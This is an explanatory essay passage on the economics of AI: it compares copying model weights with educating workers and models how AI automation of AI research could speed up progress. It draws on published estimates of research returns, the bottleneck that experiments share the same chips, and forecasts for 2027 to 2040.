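The formula compares two ways of improving existing workers and leaves out the cost of employing or running them. A bookkeeper on 30 dollars an hour costs 240 dollars a day. OpenAI's 12.5 million digital workers would run on 870,000 H100 equivalents, or about 14 to a chip. If each chip rents for 2.74 dollars an hour, each worker would cost about 4.60 dollars a day. If long contexts cut the number of workers to 1.6 million, each would cost about 36 dollars a day.

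So counting wages and rent widens the gap for work that AI can do, but a model that can't do a job is no substitute for a trained person, however cheap it is. The bookkeeper also lives on the wage, and education benefits people in ways that a wage comparison misses. Duflo points out that schooling probably also affects family size and children's health.

An owner who wants more output can buy more hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that the hardware for one AI worker would cost 15,000 dollars. They used Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the brain, which is about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> a year, and hardware that supplies 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year for each dollar of its price.

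Education can add one worker's output by making ten people 10 percent more productive, which costs 200,000 dollars at 20,000 dollars per person. Raising a new worker from birth cost at least 216,000 dollars over 18 years, according to figures in Sotala's survey. Both are much more expensive than 15,000 dollars of hardware.

Buying more hardware may also be cheaper than improving the model. For 500 million dollars, an owner could buy hardware for 33,000 more AI workers. A 10 percent improvement at the same price adds as much output only if the fleet already has 333,000 workers. If each chip runs 14 workers and costs 30,000 dollars, hardware costs only about 2,100 dollars per worker, and the fleet would need 2.4 million. Both figures ignore electricity and wear. A fleet of 100,000 is well past the size at which improving the model costs less than sending people to university, but its owner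 would still get more output for the money by buying chips first. The 2012 argument doesn't address this choice between better software and more hardware, which is the one an AI company faces, because it compares better software with better schooling.

### Why the cost of the model does not grow with N

A bookkeeper who knows payroll can't do two shops' payroll in the same hour, but any number of bookkeepers can follow the same written payroll rules at once. Economists call the bookkeeper's time a *rival* good and the rules *non-rival*. Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on this distinction in his 1990 paper *Endogenous Technological Change*. A design costs something to produce the first time, but people can then reuse it without paying to produce it again.

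Erdil and Besiroglu use the same idea in their growth model. To double its output, a firm can build a second, identical factory and hire a second set of workers, but it doesn't need a second design. If it then improves the design, both factories produce more.

Weights are non-rival in this sense, but unlike most designs, they do the work as well as describe it. A payroll manual is useless without a trained reader, and each reader costs another *c*, whereas weights need only hardware. The hardware is rival, since a chip working at full capacity for the bakery can't also work for the florist. An AI's owner therefore pays for research once and for chips in proportion to the work.

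Non-rival goods can still have a price. A developer can keep its weights secret and charge for their use, just as a patent holder can charge for a design.

### Whether education improves only the learner

Educating one person can improve the performance of many, because people teach. Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim that it improves only that person's performance is therefore false if taken literally. If someone learns a skill and teaches it to a class of 30, and each student teaches another 30, the skill reaches 900 people in the second round and 27,000 in the third. If each class takes a year, the skill reaches more people in three years than the 25,000 workers in the break-even example.

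But each of those learners has to spend the year. Teaching spreads a skill widely without making it cheaper per person, so the total cost is still about N times *c*. A primary teacher in Indonesia with 40 pupils could take about 200 children through all six grades in a 30-year career, but each child would still need six years.

Educated people can also make their colleagues more productive without formally teaching them, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos describe a 2000 study by Acemoglu and Angrist, who used American compulsory schooling laws and found only modest benefits to anyone but the learner. Enrico Moretti's 2004 study of American cities found larger benefits. When the share of college graduates in a city rose by one percentage point, the wages of people who hadn't finished high school rose by 1.9 percent, and those of other graduates by 0.4 percent.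 Part of these gains may reflect demand for less-educated workers where they are scarcer, rather than learning from colleagues.

Spillovers raise the break-even point to (1 + *s*)R/c, where *s* is other people's gain as a fraction of the learner's. Even if others gain as much as the learner does, the break-even point only rises from 25,000 to 50,000, which is a small change compared with the range in the table.

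Averages like these capture little of the value of educating inventors, whose designs can help millions of people. An extra year of school for the right engineer could be worth more than a training run. It could even lead to a better training run, because much of an AI company's research depends on how well its staff are educated. A country that cut university places to pay for chips might therefore find that its models improved more slowly.

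### Sentences and weights

Some skills are hard to teach because nobody can fully describe them. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. Those that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one, and none succeeded using written accounts alone. Economists and sociologists call this kind of know-how *tacit*. It spreads through visits and practice, and it can disappear when the people who have it retire.

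Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has compared how people and AI models pass on what they know. People mostly exchange sentences, which he estimates carry about 100 bits of information each. Identical copies of a model can exchange weights, which hold trillions of bits.

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 1.5 terabytes, or 12 trillion bits. At Hinton's figure of about 100 bits per sentence, that equals about 120 billion sentences. A person who spoke one every five seconds without sleeping would need about 19,000 years to say them all, while a machine in a fast cluster could send the file in four seconds.

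This comparison exaggerates the difference, because few of those bits encode what the model has just learned. With one sentence, a bookkeeper can teach a colleague that the flour supplier bills twice a month. The comparison also applies only to copies with the same structure and starting weights, so models from different companies have to exchange text, as people do. Even among matching copies, merging what each has learned separately can lose some of it.

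Copying does have an advantage over education for tacit skill, because copying the weights copies every skill they hold, including those that neither the developer nor the model could explain. Sotala described an extreme version, in which a population of digital minds gets nearly all its skills from a few shared modules and each mind learns very little individually. Today's fleets already come close, since every copy runs on the same weights.

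### How long the gain lasts

Schooling pays off slowly. Duflo estimated that the yearly benefits of Indonesia's programme first exceeded its yearly costs in 1996 or 1997, more than two decades after it began. The investment still returned 8.8 to 12 percent a year, but largely because the economy grew fast. If the economy had grown only 2 percent a year from the start, the programme would have lost money in three of the four versions of her calculation. In contrast, the bookkeeping company recovered its million dollars in under five months.

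A person then keeps the benefit for a whole career, while a model may be out of use within two years. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after 21 months. To allow for this, let schooling last T years and the model's improvement L years, and compare the cost per year of use:

N > (R / L) / (c / T) = RT / (cL)

If a career lasts 40 years and a model lasts 21 months, the break-even point rises from 25,000 workers to about 570,000. This assumes that the improvement is lost when the model is retired and that the developer has to pay for it again.

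Much of the work put into a model usually carries over to its successor. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new version started with everything in the old weights. A developer who trains a new model from scratch can still reuse the data, the code and the results of earlier experiments. Some things have to be redone, such as adapters, which fit only the weights they were trained on. If every successor keeps the full gain for 40 years, the break-even point is 25,000 again, and the realistic figure lies between the two.

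People also accumulate knowledge in books and institutions, but each new worker has to learn it from the beginning. In a workforce of 25,000 with 40-year careers, 625 people retire each year. Giving their replacements the same extra year of school costs $12.5 million a year for as long as the work is needed.

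## When one improvement speeds up the next

A new version of a model usually keeps most of what the old one could do, so its developer can spend the next budget on further improvement. People often call this compounding, a word that covers four processes with very different effects on the pace of progress.

### Four kinds of compounding

| Process | In the bookkeeping example | Effect on the pace |
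|---|---|---|
| One gain reaches every copy | A version that is 10 percent better lifts the fleet's earnings from 3,000 to 3,300 dollars an hour | None, because earnings rise only once |
| Gains follow one another | Another 10 percent lifts earnings to 3,630 dollars | Steady percentage growth, if the gains come at regular intervals |
| The owner reinvests the earnings | The surplus pays for more machines | Steady percentage growth, or faster if some machines go into training |
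| Better copies do the research | Copies help to develop the next version | The next gain may come sooner |

Muehlhauser and Salamon's example describes a single 10 percent gain. Successive gains of that size multiply, so it takes ln(2) / ln(1.1) ≈ 7.3 of them to double a fleet's output. At one gain every two weeks, each doubling takes about 15 weeks.

Reinvestment can be faster while it lasts. After the first improvement, each copy earns the company 1.30 dollars an hour after the 2.00 dollar rent. The surplus from 1,000 copies would cover the rent on machines for 650 more, if enough new shops want bookkeeping and the rent stays the same.

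### Training once and running many copies

An owner who gets twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and can also train a better model, which improves every copy. Epoch AI worked out the combined effect in 2025, in an analysis of what it calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property.

Let f(T, I) be the output from a model that took T operations to train and has I operations available for inference. Epoch AI makes two assumptions. Twice the inference gives twice the output, because the owner can run twice as many copies:

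f(T, I) = g(T) × I

An owner can also save on training by spending more on inference. If it cuts training by a factor of x, it can keep output the same by multiplying inference by x<sup>c</sup>:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x<sup>c</sup>)

For example, it could use a less thoroughly trained model and let it reason for longer, or sample several answers and keep the best. Since the equation holds for any x, it holds for x = T, which gives

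f(T, I) = f(1, I × T<sup>c</sup>) = g(1) × I × T<sup>c</sup>

Because g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T<sup>c</sup>. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both training and inference quadruples output.

Ord's figures give nearly the same value of c. By his rule of thumb, 25 times the training has the same effect as 100 times the inference, but the bigger model needs five times as much computing for each token. The extra training therefore cuts the computing needed for inference by a factor of 20, and c = ln(20) / ln(25) = 0.93. Doubling both training and inference would then give 3.8 times the output.

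Doubling both the number of human workers and the total spending on their education only doubles output. If a country does this with its bookkeepers, each one gets the same schooling as before and so is no more productive.

Epoch AI's basic calculation leaves out falling prices, which can keep earnings from growing as much as output. If output quadruples and the elasticity of demand for bookkeeping is 1, the owner sells four times as much for the same revenue.

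The exchange between training and inference also works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. Epoch AI shows that this need not stop the growth, because an owner who doubles both keeps their ratio the same and never has to make a large trade. But the growth can't continue forever. With c = 1, each doubling of training halves the inference that a piece of work needs, so after 39 doublings a token that now takes 530 billion operations would take one, the fewest possible. Well before that, more training would stop improving how well a model enters invoices.

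Epoch AI then imagined an economy in which AI makes the chips and all the output goes into making more of them. If K is the stock of chips and a fraction q of them does training, then

growth of K per year = (1 − q) × K × T<sup>c</sup>

growth of T per year = q × K

If q is one half, c is 1, and K and T both start at 1, the first three doublings of the chip stock take 1.05, 0.65 and 0.43 years. The stock becomes infinite after 3.14 years, so the equations must fail before then. The equations also assume that chips never wear out and that AI can do everything needed to make them. Because real chip factories take years to build, much of the recent work on feedback holds hardware fixed and examines what software could do alone.

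### Copies that do the research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give an early example of AI improving AI. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. If improvements like this let the same chips do more research, the next one may come sooner.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the process with an equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much research work the AI does with a given amount of computing, and let H be the hardware. If AI does all the research, then

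growth rate of A = k × (A × H)<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

The product A × H is the research labour the hardware supplies, and k is a constant. As with teams of copies, λ measures how much the work speeds up when labour is added. If λ is 0.6, which is within Ord's range for swarms of agents, doubling the copies makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

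With the hardware fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Each 10 percent gain in A therefore multiplies the wait for the next one by 1.1<sup>β−λ</sup>. The table assumes λ is 0.6 and the first gain takes two weeks.

| β | λ/β | Each wait, compared with the one before | Time until efficiency is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.95 percent shorter | 2.0 years |
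| 0.6 | 1 | The same | 2.8 years |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.96 percent longer | 4.0 years |

When β is 0.5, the waits form a series that has a finite sum even though it never ends:

1 + 0.9905 + 0.9905<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9905) = about 105

An infinite number of gains would therefore fit into 105 times the first wait, or about four years. Real software would reach a physical limit first, and progress would slow as it approached that limit. Progress would also speed up very slowly at the start, doubling its pace only after efficiency had risen about a thousandfold.

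The loop depends on copying, which lets the owner give each gain to every research copy at once. If a 10 percent gain reached only one of 1,000 research copies, their combined capacity would rise by 0.01 percent, and the next gain would come no sooner in practice.

Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains it with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two of these researchers on the same hardware. Suppose the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take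 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and all later doublings happen within eight months of the start. In the slow case, the number of papers required triples each time, so r = ln(2) / ln(3) = 0.63. In the fast case, it grows by half each time, so r = ln(2) / ln(1.5) = 1.71.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how much it speeds up also depends on λ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three fields of AI and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

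But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe if the copies duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years.

Both calculations start from today's pace, but copies that could do all of AI research would raise that pace too. Leading developers employ thousands of researchers, while copies running on their chips could do the work of millions. Forethought's rough guess is that efficiency would go from doubling every six months to every month or two. This one-time jump doesn't require r to be above 1. At an r of 0.7, starting from one month, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

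### Published estimates of r

Nobody has a fully automated laboratory to measure, so the estimates come from past research, almost all of it done by people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several of these estimates with a new one.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
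| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Authors of papers |
| Language models, efficiency of training | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Authors of papers |
| AI models, mainly efficiency of inference | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Staff at leading AI companies |

The chess estimate is based on the best data. Stockfish's developers measure how much each change to the open-source program improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and compared them with the number of tests the developers had run. For each of the other fields it studied, Epoch AI had only one data point, an average rate of progress over several years. Its central estimates for those fields included 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

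The number of copies that a fleet can run depends on the efficiency of inference, but the computer vision and language model estimates measure the efficiency of training. Tadepalli's estimate comes closer to what the copying argument needs. Its main source is the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after allowing for better hardware. Combined with three estimates based on training, this gives efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. Staff at the leading companies grew by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold, so

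r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The value of r depends heavily on how efficiency is measured. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold annual fall in cost would give an r of about 3, while Zhu's fall in posted prices would give 0.85. Neither figure accounts for hardware getting cheaper.

Other problems affect the whole table. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies were adding computing power rapidly during these years, and that some of the best ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale. With fixed hardware, r could be lower, but it could also be higher because most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. Allowing for these and for new abilities, Forethought guesses that r is between 1 and 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware.

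A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, worried that readers would mistake the formality of such estimates for evidence. That is a fair concern, because the numbers in the table are not reliable to three digits. The estimates still narrow the range of plausible values somewhat. Epoch AI cites an r of about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole, and most of the estimates for software are several times higher.

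### Experiments need the same chips

The main objection to the feedback model is that thinking is only part of research. Researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests of AI software run on the same chips as the copies doing the research.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, and each idea takes one chip-day of thinking and one chip-day of testing, so the developer can get through 500 ideas a day. If the copies think 10 percent more efficiently, each idea takes 0.91 chip-days of thinking and still one of testing. The total rises to 524 ideas a day, a gain of under 5 percent. Even if thinking took no chip time, the chips could test only 1,000 ideas a day, so research could at most double in speed and the loop would stop.

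How serious this is depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is roughly the percentage by which a company raises its computing per researcher when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, the company can substitute between researchers and computing fairly easily. If it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back the work, and software feedback can't keep accelerating unless ideas become easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible.

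They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests easy substitution. Their second model assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. From the same data, it gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and suggests no substitution. The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, but experiments near the frontier became more expensive as frontier models grew so fast.

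The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to work other than final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

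In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of the research budget. If a third of the money goes to researchers and the rest to computing, the language model estimate of 1.89 falls to 0.63, and the loop slows down.

One of Forethought's replies to the objection is that better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. In the example above, needing 10 percent less computing power for both thinking and testing would allow the full 10 percent more ideas. This works only if researchers can keep testing models of the same ability. If every test has to be a tenth the size of the largest training run, it will take as many chips as before, because the developer will use the better software to train a more capable model on all its hardware.

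The copies could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With plenty of cheap labour from the copies, a developer could check every experiment for bugs before it ran, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and favour research that needs few chips, such as better tools and instructions for agents.

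Some evidence for this reply came in October 2026 from *TasteVal*, in which Jaffe and Sherburn had AI models and 24 human experts choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran the experiments for both. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If each idea in the example needed less testing by the same factor, research could go up to 4.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and none of them was a frontier training run.

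Even when experiments do limit progress, the limit may be far away. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula that economists might use for an elasticity of about 0.83:

research output = (½ × computing<sup>−0.2</sup> + ½ × labour<sup>−0.2</sup>)<sup>−5</sup>

With equal weights, as here, output is 1 when computing and labour are both 1. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, and output approaches (½)<sup>−5</sup> = 32. Davidson gives the limit as about 30. This limit would eventually end the acceleration, but only once a year's progress took less than two weeks.

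Training adds a separate delay, because the owner can't replace the old copies until the new weights exist. Chan and colleagues note that training can take three months or more. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A developer whose training became 30 times more efficient could cut the run to a third of its length and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing. Developers can also keep improving an existing model, as Moonshot AI did with K3.

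### Thorstad's case against a lasting acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind would last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold back everything else, and physical limits eventually apply. One of his examples is computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

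This example shows that β is above zero, but progress slows down only if β is larger than λ. Forethought estimates that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Chips therefore have a high r, even though ideas for improving them have become much harder to find.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in performance, for instance at chess. This matters more for research than for bookkeeping. Twice as many copies can keep the books for twice as many shops without being any smarter, but a crowd of mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would.

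The existing estimates make it hard to meet his demand for strong evidence. Only one of the four ranges in the table lies entirely above 1, and that estimate falls below 1 when divided by three to account for the resources experiments require.

### How much research AI does now

The feedback model assumes that AI does all the research, but in 2026 people still do much of it. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. It reached this figure by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and using its own models to rate how far AI had taken it over. The company has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

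If AI finished its 26 percent of the job instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, Amdahl's law says the whole job would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, however many copies the company ran. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90 percent of the job instantly. Claude already wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May, which suggests that writing code was not the main thing holding up research.

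*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In its model, progress accelerates without further growth in staff or computing if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

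Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that early 2025 models had made little difference to productivity, so they attribute the fourfold gain to those 16 points. This gives 4<sup>1/16</sup> = 1.09, or a 9 percent gain per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required staff to become more than nine times as productive. The researchers also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

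Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, although it seems to be getting stronger. This depends on their assumption that the return to research is 1. If the return were 1.89, the table's estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the loop would already be past it. But that estimate counts only people as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing.

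AI companies are giving more of their chips to research copies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent.

In its November 2026 report on the range of tasks AI can do, METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers METR can check. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

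In Tadepalli's model, more efficient software lets a developer run more copies, but people still have to do the tasks the software can't, so they become the bottleneck. If the software learns to do every research task without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to be spread over more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating, both efficiency and ability have to improve fast enough.

In Tadepalli's main calculation, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. This gives ability a return of 3.45, on a scale where 1 is enough, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. METR's faster doubling time would raise the 3.45 to about 4.1, leaving efficiency still the weaker of the two. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49 percent of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this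 as a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The speed at which the same chips become able to do more research work may therefore be the most valuable thing to measure for the feedback loop.

### Forecasts for the next few years

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

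Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the chess estimate, expects a longer wait. In a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Copying does little to hasten the first AI that can replace a top researcher, because copying a model that can't do the job doesn't make it more capable. It matters more once that AI exists, because the developer could run it on all its available chips within hours. The forecast for 2028 leaves at most a year between the two events, and over a period that short, r may matter less than the size of the initial jump in research speed. At an r of 0.7, efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first year if the jump cuts its doubling time from six months to one month. If experiments limit the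 jump to a factor of two, efficiency rises less than eightfold at the same r.
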